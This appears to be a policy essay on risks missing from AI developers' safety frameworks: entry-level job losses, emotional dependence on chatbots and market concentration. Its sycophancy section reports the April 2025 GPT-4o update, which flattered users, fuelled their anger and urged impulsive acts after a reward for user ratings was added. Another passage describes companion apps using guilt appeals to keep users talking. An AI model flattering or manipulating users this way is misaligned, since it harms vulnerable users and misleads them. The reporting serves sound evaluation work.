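Economists disagree much more about the future. Some expect modest effects, and earlier waves of automation eventually raised real wages for many workers, after considerable hardship for those who lost their jobs. Others argue that wages and employment could fall a long way if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. They disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do almost everything more cheaply than people, including any new kinds of work the economy creates. Today's employment figures aren't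 enough to resolve this, because current systems still need human oversight on complex tasks.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analyses records from the US payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks, then compares employment across groups and ages.

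The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 is 19% less than 110). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

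The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, since departures from exposed jobs did not rise. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and did not appear in the same way where people mainly work alongside it. This difference is some of the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the decline.

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. They checked several other explanations by comparing occupations that were otherwise similar. The table shows how far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

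| What the researchers controlled for | Relative fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | 17.3 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote or hybrid work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote work in advertisements and degrees together | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

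Education is the hardest of these to interpret. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the lower figures are more accurate. But AI may also be good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, and controlling for education would then remove part of AI's effect.

The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. A figure of 19% for the whole US economy would therefore be unjustified.

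### Recent graduates and the case against AI as the cause

Several economists think something other than AI is behind young people's difficulties. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, Iscenko and Curto Millet (EIG, 2026) called the AI explanation flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before that release, and he suspects remote work is a cause. The article also cites a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

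Employ America, a US policy group, notes that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, when recent graduates' prospects had already been worsening for years. This gives good reason to doubt that AI caused the early part of the decline. The argument is weaker for 2025 and 2026, because the gap in the ADP data kept widening as more people began using AI at work. The exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic but were roughly back to their earlier position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

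The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young workers without degrees as well as for graduates, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not driving the weak job market. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among occupations with few graduates, employment grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed. AI could therefore also affect some young people without degrees, such as those who would have gone into customer service.

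AI's contribution to the fall in entry-level hiring is plausible, and the case has become stronger since 2025, but nobody has established its size.

### What developers measure

Anthropic's main contribution is the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, including how complex each task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the sample was a million conversations in Claude's app and a million transcripts from the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

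In the business transcripts, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Its success rate fell to 50% at around 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that in the app the rate would fall to 50% at about 19 hours, probably because users can correct Claude as they go. These rates are limited because Claude judged its own success and people choose which tasks to give it. Allowing for failures, Anthropic cut its estimate of how much AI could add to annual US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2.

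The Index also separates automation, where Claude does a task for someone, from augmentation, where the two collaborate. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations in the app in February 2026, up from 52% three months earlier, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of users. Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work* reports that more than 35% of about 9,700 respondents expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year. Those who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their job security and pay. The survey is a poor way to find people who lost their jobs to Claude, because its respondents were Claude users.

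OpenAI's GDPval test gives models a fixed list of economically valuable tasks and compares their work with that of industry professionals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its 2025 result that the systems then available matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time. Models have improved considerably since then. Because every model gets the same tasks, a test like GDPval is better than usage data for comparing models. Developers can also run it before release. But Bengio and colleagues caution that such benchmarks may not reliably predict effects on employment or wages.

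Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* also models the US economy of 2030. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in scenarios with unprecedented growth. These results depend on chosen assumptions, and readers can enter their own.

In Anthropic's study of itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that junior jobs have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Over the same period, its use of AI agents grew rapidly, and by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic calls itself a possible leading indicator for the wider economy, but it is an unusual employer, and the study does not show that the agents caused the change in hiring.

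### Measurements without thresholds

Anthropic writes on its economics team's web page, *Economics*, that reliable data should inform the decisions of "workers, employers, and policymakers", but it does not list its own decisions about releasing models among them.

This fits the frameworks, since neither the twelve that Bengio and colleagues summarise nor the later ones from Anthropic and OpenAI list job losses.

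Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest thing to an employment threshold, because a model can cross it by being able to replace the company's own research staff. It shows that a developer can define a threshold in terms of replacing workers, although its purpose is unrelated to the researchers' livelihoods.

### An attempt to write an employment threshold

Suppose a developer added the following commitment to its framework. All the numbers are invented.

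> If a model can complete 60% of the tasks in any occupation with more than 500,000 US workers at professional quality, we will not release it until we have safeguards that keep job losses in that occupation below 5%.

This has the same parts as a commitment on weapons: an indicator, a trigger level and a response. The first difficulty is deciding whether a model has reached 60%. Claude's results depended heavily on the test. Suppose "professional quality" meant succeeding half the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. The same model would fail in the business transcripts, where its success rate fell to 50% at 3.5 hours, and pass in the app, where the estimate was 19 hours. The developer would have to specify how much help a person may give, and different employers will give different amounts.

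A model may pass a test before release and still eliminate no jobs. The test measures what the model can do, but the number of clerks a firm employs also depends on how many customers it attracts. A firm with ten clerks could therefore end up with eight or twelve using the same model.

The developer could avoid this problem by using employment itself as the indicator. The commitment might then take effect when employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by 10 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The 10-point threshold is also invented, but it can be tested on real data.

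The first problem is delay. The effect builds up slowly, through hires that employers never make. Payroll data arrive quickly, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues published figures for June 2026 in August, but they first documented the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. By then, the developer would have released several successors to the model it had promised to hold back.

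Early figures could also exaggerate the eventual loss. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines why job losses appear before job creation, partly by comparing existing employers with new entrants in 84 US industries between 1978 and 1998. A threshold based on the first few years of data might take effect just before new firms start hiring.

The developer then has to choose its data and decide what else might have caused the fall. The commitment would take effect with the 13.2-point gap in the ADP figures for 2022 to 2024, but not with the 2.2-point gap in the government survey. In the ADP figures up to June 2026, the gap is 17.9 points without controls, well above the trigger, and 9.1 points after controlling for education, just below it. A company that wanted to release its model could choose the lower figure and reasonably defend that choice.

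Even a clear result would not show whose model was responsible, because employment figures combine the effects of every AI system that employers use. The ADP records do not name the firms, so researchers cannot match them to data on which companies adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the sharpest decline in states with the highest use of Claude relative to their workforce, but people in those states presumably use other companies' models more as well. If Anthropic held back its next model, a call centre could buy one from OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic would lose revenue without saving many jobs.

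The most serious problem is how a developer would respond to job losses. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen because few people have a legitimate need for the answer. But a request to draft a reply to an unhappy customer is the same whether it comes from a clerk who wants to finish early or from an employer who has just dismissed the clerk. Bengio and colleagues note that risks to jobs and gains in productivity often come from the same applications.

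Employment has fallen mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, so the developer could try to restrict automation while still allowing collaboration. It might be able to detect a program that sends thousands of customer emails without a person checking them, but it could not tell whether the program had replaced a team of ten or belonged to a one-woman business that could never have afforded staff.

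Bengio and colleagues also mention releasing AI more slowly so that workers can adapt, and prioritising systems that complement them. Developers at least control how quickly they release AI, but slower release delays the benefits along with the losses and works poorly if only one company does it. To prioritise systems that complement workers, a developer would need to predict whether a system will replace workers or help them, which is often difficult.

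### Notice to government instead of a delay

Most of these problems matter less if the commitment does not block a release. The developer could instead promise to inform the government when a model reaches 60% on the test (the same invented number), name the occupations concerned and publish the results. It could then report every three months on how much customers use the model for work in those occupations and how often they automate it.

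A false alarm would do little harm under this version, because the developer would only have to send a report, not give up a product launch. The developer would not need to prove that its model had caused any job losses, and the notice would arrive before the employment data. Rival models would also be less of a problem if several developers sent notices, because a labour ministry could combine the notices.

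Anthropic's framework already relies mainly on regular reports for misaligned systems, so a reporting commitment would fit there. It would still be weaker than a promise to maintain safeguards, because reporting alone doesn't protect anyone.

Governments would also need something useful to do with the information. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on retraining, the obvious policy, as mixed. If improving models triggered notices for dozens of occupations at once, officials might reasonably start to ignore them.

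The reports after release might be more valuable than the initial warning. Researchers have little data on which occupations use AI, so they usually estimate usage from exposure scores. Developers have much better records of how people use their models. Anthropic already publishes some of this information voluntarily, but a commitment would make it harder for the company to stop if the results became embarrassing.

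## Emotional dependence and weakened human judgement

Developers have done more about risks to human autonomy, the other systemic risk in the 2026 edition, than about job losses. OpenAI now tests new models for replies that encourage emotional dependence, which is one part of the risk. But the test is not part of the company's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI published it without setting a score at which it would have to hold a model back.

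Bengio and colleagues focus mainly on two ways AI could weaken people's ability to think and decide for themselves. People who rely on an AI system to think for them may lose skills or stop checking its answers, and people who turn to a chatbot for company may become lonelier or dependent on it.

### Reliance on AI and critical thinking

Cognitive offloading means delegating mental work to a tool or another person. It often makes sense, and the drawback appears only when someone has to manage without the help. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after they began working with it. In another, with 666 participants, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. That result is weaker because participants rated themselves, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

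Randomised trials avoid the second problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports several, with 1,222 people in total, on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants did better with AI help, but once it was removed they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and miss out on working through difficulties. Whether the effect builds up over years of use is a separate question that matters more for society as a whole.

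Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and to discount evidence against it. Researchers knew of it from aviation long before chatbots. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The bias can extend to opinions. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the views it suggested, both in their text and in their own beliefs. This can happen without anyone deliberately manipulating them.

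Bengio and colleagues mostly list remedies for employers and schools, such as drills that test whether staff rely too much on an AI system. They also note that people delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so a rule that makes them do the work themselves removes much of the benefit.

### Companionship and loneliness

In the best-known experiment on emotional dependence, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). A personal conversation might be about what the participant was most grateful for.

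The random assignments had small effects, some of them unexpected. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice version ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, and those who used the engaging voice were the least dependent. These advantages faded with longer daily use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent.

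The result that attracted more attention was that participants who used ChatGPT longest did worse on all four of the study's measures. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

| Measure | Scale | Average at the start | Coefficient for longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 (after a week) | +0.10 |
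| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.20 (after a week) | +0.04 |

The four coefficients control for participants' starting values, age and gender. All are statistically significant but small, and the average participant began near the bottom of the dependence scale.

This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the researchers assigned the voice and the topic, which were also the subjects of their preregistered questions. Participants decided how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier overall. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did socialising, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays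 or the season could explain both changes.

OpenAI had never studied its users' attachment to ChatGPT before this project, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that the company also analysed roughly 3 million real voice conversations by 6,000 heavy users over three months, or about 500 per user. The New York Times reports that the heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names.

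Two newer studies reached different conclusions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year, far longer than most such studies last. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, which helps only if their model of who drops out is right. The study is also observational, so, like the result on heavy use of ChatGPT, it can't establish cause and effect.

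The other study is a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. This challenges the idea that companions are addictive by nature, but their design also matters. An audit described in the same paper found that five of six major companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with tactics, such as guilt appeals, that kept people talking for longer.

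Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems right. Some studies they cite found that chatbots relieve loneliness, and one found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Heavy use is fairly consistently linked to poor well-being, but researchers have not established how much of the poor well-being chatbots cause. Existing vulnerabilities also seem to lead people to use AI more heavily. So even if a chatbot did not cause its users' difficulties, its heaviest users may be the people a bad reply would hurt most.

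### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI changed its testing after a mistake in April 2025. On 24 April, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

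The cause lay partly in training, in which a developer rewards a model for some replies and not for others. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI thinks that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

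OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to a lonely person with no bad intentions could pass them.

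Afterwards, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over behaviour and personality problems, even where it could not measure them exactly. It acknowledged that it had reviewed general behaviour less rigorously than the risks it tracked.

### A test for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. It had drawn up a guide that distinguishes healthy use from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the share of weekly users who showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT at roughly 0.15%, and the share of messages with such signs at 0.03%.

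The test uses conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. The new model writes a reply, and another language model judges whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence. The score is the share of replies that do not break the policy. The table shows the results from two documents that OpenAI published 16 days apart, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

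| Model | Score published 27 October | Score published 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 50.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | – | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 78.5% |

The improvement between August and October is large on either set of figures. OpenAI also estimated that replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance had become about 80% less common in real use. Clinicians who compared the October model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired answers. Their ratings of sensitive conversations matched only 71–77% of the time.

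The August model's score rose 18 points in just over two weeks, although the model was the same. OpenAI had warned that the test might evolve, and the conversations or the grading presumably changed. This matters little when comparing models within one document, but a threshold needs a test that stays the same.

GPT-5.1 Instant failed 5.5% of the difficult conversations in the emotional reliance test, compared with 1.4% for the version it replaced. Early measurements in real use also suggested a decline, though with low confidence. OpenAI disclosed this, said it was investigating and released the model. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) noted that the same update was meant to make ChatGPT warmer and more conversational. Releasing the model may have been reasonable, since it still did much better than the August one. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for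 its tracked categories but not for emotional reliance, so the lower score did not trigger any safeguards required by the framework.

OpenAI has since made the test more realistic. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulated user now holds a long conversation with the model, responding to what it writes, and every reply from the model counts towards the score. This can reveal a model whose replies start well but gradually get worse. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has stricter rules for users it believes are under 18. The model should not engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

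OpenAI introduced the original test about three months before the International AI Safety Report first included a heading on human autonomy, so the report cannot have prompted it. OpenAI's work instead influenced the report, which cites the company's 0.15% estimate as evidence of the risk.

Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's safety frameworks don't cover human autonomy, but the companies may still test for emotional dependence. OpenAI tests for it, even though its framework doesn't include the test.

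### How many people 0.15% is

OpenAI published the 0.15% estimate without a number of users. The same announcement estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues convert into approximately 490,000 people. Their conversion implies about 700 million weekly users, a figure based on a 2025 study of ChatGPT use and so close in date to OpenAI's estimate. With that many users, 0.15% is about 1.05 million people a week.

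That number may overstate or understate how many people are affected. OpenAI explains that a system able to find most of the rare cases will also flag some people by mistake. If it wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, about 700,000 of the 1.05 million would be false alarms. But the estimate covers a single week, so the total over a year is higher if different people show signs of attachment in different weeks.

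Even a third of a million people would be a lot for one product. If attachment to ChatGPT seriously harmed 1% of the 1.05 million (the 1% is an invented figure), that would be more than 10,000 people, although 99.85% of users would show no sign of a problem in any given week. The harm would also be spread over many countries and families, with no single event to investigate.

### What a score for single conversations leaves out

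The International AI Safety Report describes the risk to autonomy in terms of how widespread AI use affects people and institutions. OpenAI narrowed part of this risk to the question of whether a given reply in a conversation breaks a policy. This made the problem manageable, because the company could compare two versions of a model before release, find the bad replies and train the model to give better ones, all within months of the GPT-4o episode. Nothing comparable has happened with job losses, which better replies would not prevent.

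A chatbot's reply can comply with its developer's policy and still prolong a user's dependence. OpenAI published an example answer to someone who prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The answer encourages human connection, then asks what makes conversations with ChatGPT feel better. Platformer objected that this was an odd way to reduce someone's dependence, because it invites the user to keep chatting and compliment the chatbot. To find out whether such replies prolong dependence, researchers would have to follow users over time, as Fang and colleagues did for four weeks.

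The score also does not account for how much people use the product. If bad replies become 80% rarer while the number of conversations grows fivefold, users receive as many bad replies as before. Some effects can also occur without bad replies. A student who gets a correct, friendly solution to every maths problem may never learn to persist with a hard one. Millions of people who write with the same model may shift slightly in their opinions, which could affect a national debate even if the change in any one essay is too small to matter. A test for emotional reliance would not detect either effect.

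Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects highly speculative and say that researchers lack methods for measuring them. Outside researchers also have little access to data on real conversations. OpenAI has that data, and it could give randomly chosen users different versions of a model and survey them over a year or more. More simply, it could publish each year the share of users who show signs of attachment, measured the same way each time. OpenAI has warned that its future figures may not be comparable with the 0.15%, so for now a rise or fall would not show whether dependence was becoming more common.

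## Market concentration and single points of failure

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had a section on the risk of many organisations, such as banks and hospitals, relying on the same AI model. The 2026 edition has no such section, and none of the twelve safety frameworks it summarises lists the risk. Training cannot change how many organisations rely on a model, although it can improve how a chatbot replies to a lonely user.

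### How one fault could reach many sectors

Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies control an industry. A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown disrupts the whole system. The 2025 International AI Safety Report links the two through the cost of building a leading model.

Training the first model with today's standard architecture cost an estimated $930 in 2017, while training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million in 2023. Bengio and colleagues now put the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million and cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation, sums that few companies can raise.

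Companies that can afford to develop advanced AI models gain further advantages from having more customers. Suppose two developers each spend $500 million on a model. One has 100 million customers and has to recover $5 from each, while the other has 5 million and has to recover $100. The larger developer also collects more data from its users, which it can use to improve its next model.

Organisations in many sectors therefore build on the same few models. A bank might use a model to look for fraud, while a hospital uses the same one to summarise notes and a ministry to sort applications. If the model has a security flaw, an attacker could exploit it in all three places at once. A bias could spread in the same way but attract less attention. If the model underrates a job applicant, a dozen employers might turn that person down, each believing it made its own decision.

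### The evidence for each step

The evidence of market concentration is much better than the evidence about what would happen in a failure. The International AI Safety Report 2025 cited a 2024 figure that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled 67% of cloud computing services, on which many AI developers and their customers depend. Bengio and colleagues cite a newer estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data centre AI chips at any one time.

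A government would most need to know how many hospitals would have to stop work if a particular model failed, but both figures describe only the supply of computing power.

Some trends work against market concentration. The 2026 International AI Safety Report estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. It also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Building the best model has become more expensive, but building one that is nearly as good has become cheaper. A hospital that only needs a good summary may therefore have more suppliers to choose from than the cost of training the best models suggests.

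However, having more suppliers would not necessarily prevent shared failures. Separately developed models sometimes process information in similar ways and may have the same weaknesses. A bank that keeps a second model in reserve is protected if its main supplier goes offline, but perhaps not if a fraudster finds a trick that fools both models.

The 2025 edition relied on scenarios to describe the failures themselves, and acknowledged that researchers had no established way to model how a fault in an AI system would spread through society. The harm depends largely on whether people can still do the work themselves. An outage is a brief inconvenience if doctors can go back to writing their own notes, but it could be dangerous if the hospital has cut the staff who used to do the work.

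### What the 2026 edition keeps

The report still covers single points of failure, but now in the chapter on risk management. Bengio and colleagues list them among ten challenges for policymakers. They write that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a single fault could affect several sectors at once.

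Developers and regulators struggle to keep track of everything a popular model is used for, so they cannot test it thoroughly for every use. Repairing a model after release is also difficult, because the repair can disrupt the businesses that depend on it.

India's technology minister lists concentration of power in his foreword, which leads readers to expect a review of the subject, but the International AI Safety Report contains only brief, related remarks in sections on other subjects. Bengio and colleagues note in the section on jobs that AI may shift earnings from workers to owners of capital, including shareholders in AI companies. They also warn, in the section on societal resilience, that systems which help governments analyse vast amounts of data could enable surveillance and social control.

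In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the February edition, the report's chair worried that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies and that politicians could use it to strengthen their hold on power against opponents. He said that the media and the public give such issues less attention than they deserve. He had just been speaking as a researcher, not as chair, and he was not criticising the report, but that edition had dropped the section that dealt with monopolies.

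### Power in developers' documents

In one of Bengio's examples, a politician misuses AI to spy on opponents, but the developer in the other can become very powerful without misusing anything, just by selling a product that people like. The 2025 edition covered both cases under one heading. It expected a few companies to dominate decisions about AI, and it warned that companies or governments could use AI for censorship and control.

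Neither market concentration nor single points of failure is a tracked category in the frameworks that the International AI Safety Report summarises, or in the newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers discuss power mainly in documents about their values.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how its models should think and behave, discusses at some length how AI could help people seize power illegitimately. People who did this in the past needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. AI could remove this check by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate attempts to concentrate power, even if Anthropic asks. This refusal is an absolute rule for the most extreme attempts.

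Under Anthropic's constitution, the legitimacy of power depends partly on whether someone gains it through a fair process and remains accountable. The constitution treats seeking advantage as a normal part of business and politics, so if a company wins most of the market with a better product, its power would not normally be illegitimate. The constitution addresses seizures of power much more directly than it addresses Anthropic's own commercial position.

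OpenAI's 2018 Charter comes closer to limiting the company's own position. In it, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. It also promised that if another project with similar values and enough concern for safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This is a sort of if-then commitment, but the trigger is a rival's technical progress, so OpenAI could supply every bank in Europe without triggering it.

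These documents matter, particularly if they shape how a model is trained, but they do not make power a tracked category, because neither specifies a test result that would delay a release.

A developer could write such a test for misuse. Red-teamers could pose as officials who want to cancel an election and see how much the model helps them. They could also look for hidden loyalties, where somebody has secretly trained the model to favour a particular person or company. Such tests would be difficult, but they would examine the model itself, as tests for weapons do. Examining a model cannot reveal its developer's market share, so the company would have to look at its customer list instead.

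### When success is part of the hazard

A developer's ordinary commercial success contributes to the risk from market concentration, since each large contract can add to the number of organisations that would fail together. By contrast, a developer loses little business by refusing customers who want to build biological weapons, although the safeguards cost money and may inconvenience some biologists.

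Consider a hypothetical developer that promises to take precautions once a third of a country's hospitals rely on its model. Its sales team would be paid to reach the threshold that its safety team was monitoring. The company would also decide how to measure reliance. If it supplied 60% of the hospitals that use AI to summarise notes but only 2% of all hospital software, it could report the 2% and stay below the threshold.

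Developers lose money and customers when their models go down, so they have a reason to prevent outages. They have much less reason to make it easy for customers to switch to a competitor. A hospital that could switch to another model within an hour would be safer in an outage, but its supplier could lose it just as quickly. Developers are therefore likely to spend more on preventing outages than on helping customers prepare for them.

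Developers lack a full incentive even to prevent breakdowns. If a faulty model lets fraudsters empty bank accounts, the developer might refund the bank's fees while the bank and its customers bear the larger loss. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, because a company has less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people.

A developer might argue that its success makes the world safer, because a careful company in the lead is better than a reckless one. The competitive pressure that Bengio and colleagues describe gives this argument some support, since more competitors could also mean more rushed releases. But a company that would benefit from the argument is badly placed to judge it. Developers also could not easily reduce market concentration among themselves, since an agreement to divide up customers would normally break competition law.

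### Whether regulators are better placed

One could argue that market concentration does not belong in a safety framework, because competition authorities already deal with dominant companies and financial supervisors deal with suppliers that too many banks depend on.

Competition authorities can partly limit concentration in the AI market. The International AI Safety Report 2025 notes that small AI firms quickly become acquisition targets for larger ones. An authority can block such takeovers or act against a company that unfairly shuts out its rivals. But European and American competition law generally allows a company to win a large share of the market with a better product, and it can't make a $500 million training run cheap. These authorities may keep the market from becoming more concentrated than its costs require, but they are unlikely to produce a market with dozens of leading developers.

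Finance offers a more direct precedent because banks already had this problem with cloud computing. Each bank could have a sensible contract with its supplier, but no bank could see how many others would be disrupted if that supplier failed. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors see this by requiring banks to report their technology contracts. Banks must also consider whether they depend too much on one supplier and plan how they would leave a supplier of important services.

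The European supervisory authorities then use this information to designate some suppliers as critical, based partly on how many financial firms rely on them and how hard they would be to replace. They can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes, which the supplier must either follow or explain why it will not. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier.

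In November 2025, the authorities published their first list of 19 critical suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. Leaving those developers out is reasonable if banks do not yet depend heavily on them, and the authorities can revise the list. Oversight of the three cloud companies may also give some indirect protection to banks that use models through them, but checking a data centre's backup power does not show whether a model update has made fraud detection worse.

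Britain has moved more slowly. Its rules for critical suppliers to the financial sector took effect at the start of 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any companies as critical.

On this evidence, supervisors are better placed than developers to measure shared dependence, and they do not profit from it. This supports the reply on breakdowns. But the EU rules make dependence on a few suppliers safer without doing much to reduce it. They also cover only finance, so the Act does not provide a supervisor for a hospital that uses the same model as a bank.

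Supervisors would also need developers' help. Only the developer can release an update to a few customers first, keep the previous version available in case something goes wrong, or count how many customers in each sector use a model. A developer could promise to do these things in its safety framework, and a supervisor could check that it does. These promises would not require the company to limit its own sales.

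Bengio's other worry, about politicians, falls largely outside the work of bank supervisors and competition authorities. A bank supervisor has no reason to ask whether a model would help a president spy on journalists, and a competition authority might find nothing wrong with the contract to supply it. A developer can test whether the model would help before releasing it, but if the president's office is a large customer, somebody outside the company should see the results.

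## What the EU Code and California law make developers consider

Developers choose which risks go into their voluntary safety frameworks, but the EU and California now require developers of the most capable models to deal with certain risks. The EU's list of risks to consider is longer than the report's, though a developer can drop most of them after analysing them. Only four are compulsory, and most frameworks already covered three of those.

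### Who follows the EU Code

The EU AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, by which it means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act leaves the method fairly open. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out one method in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that does not sign the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

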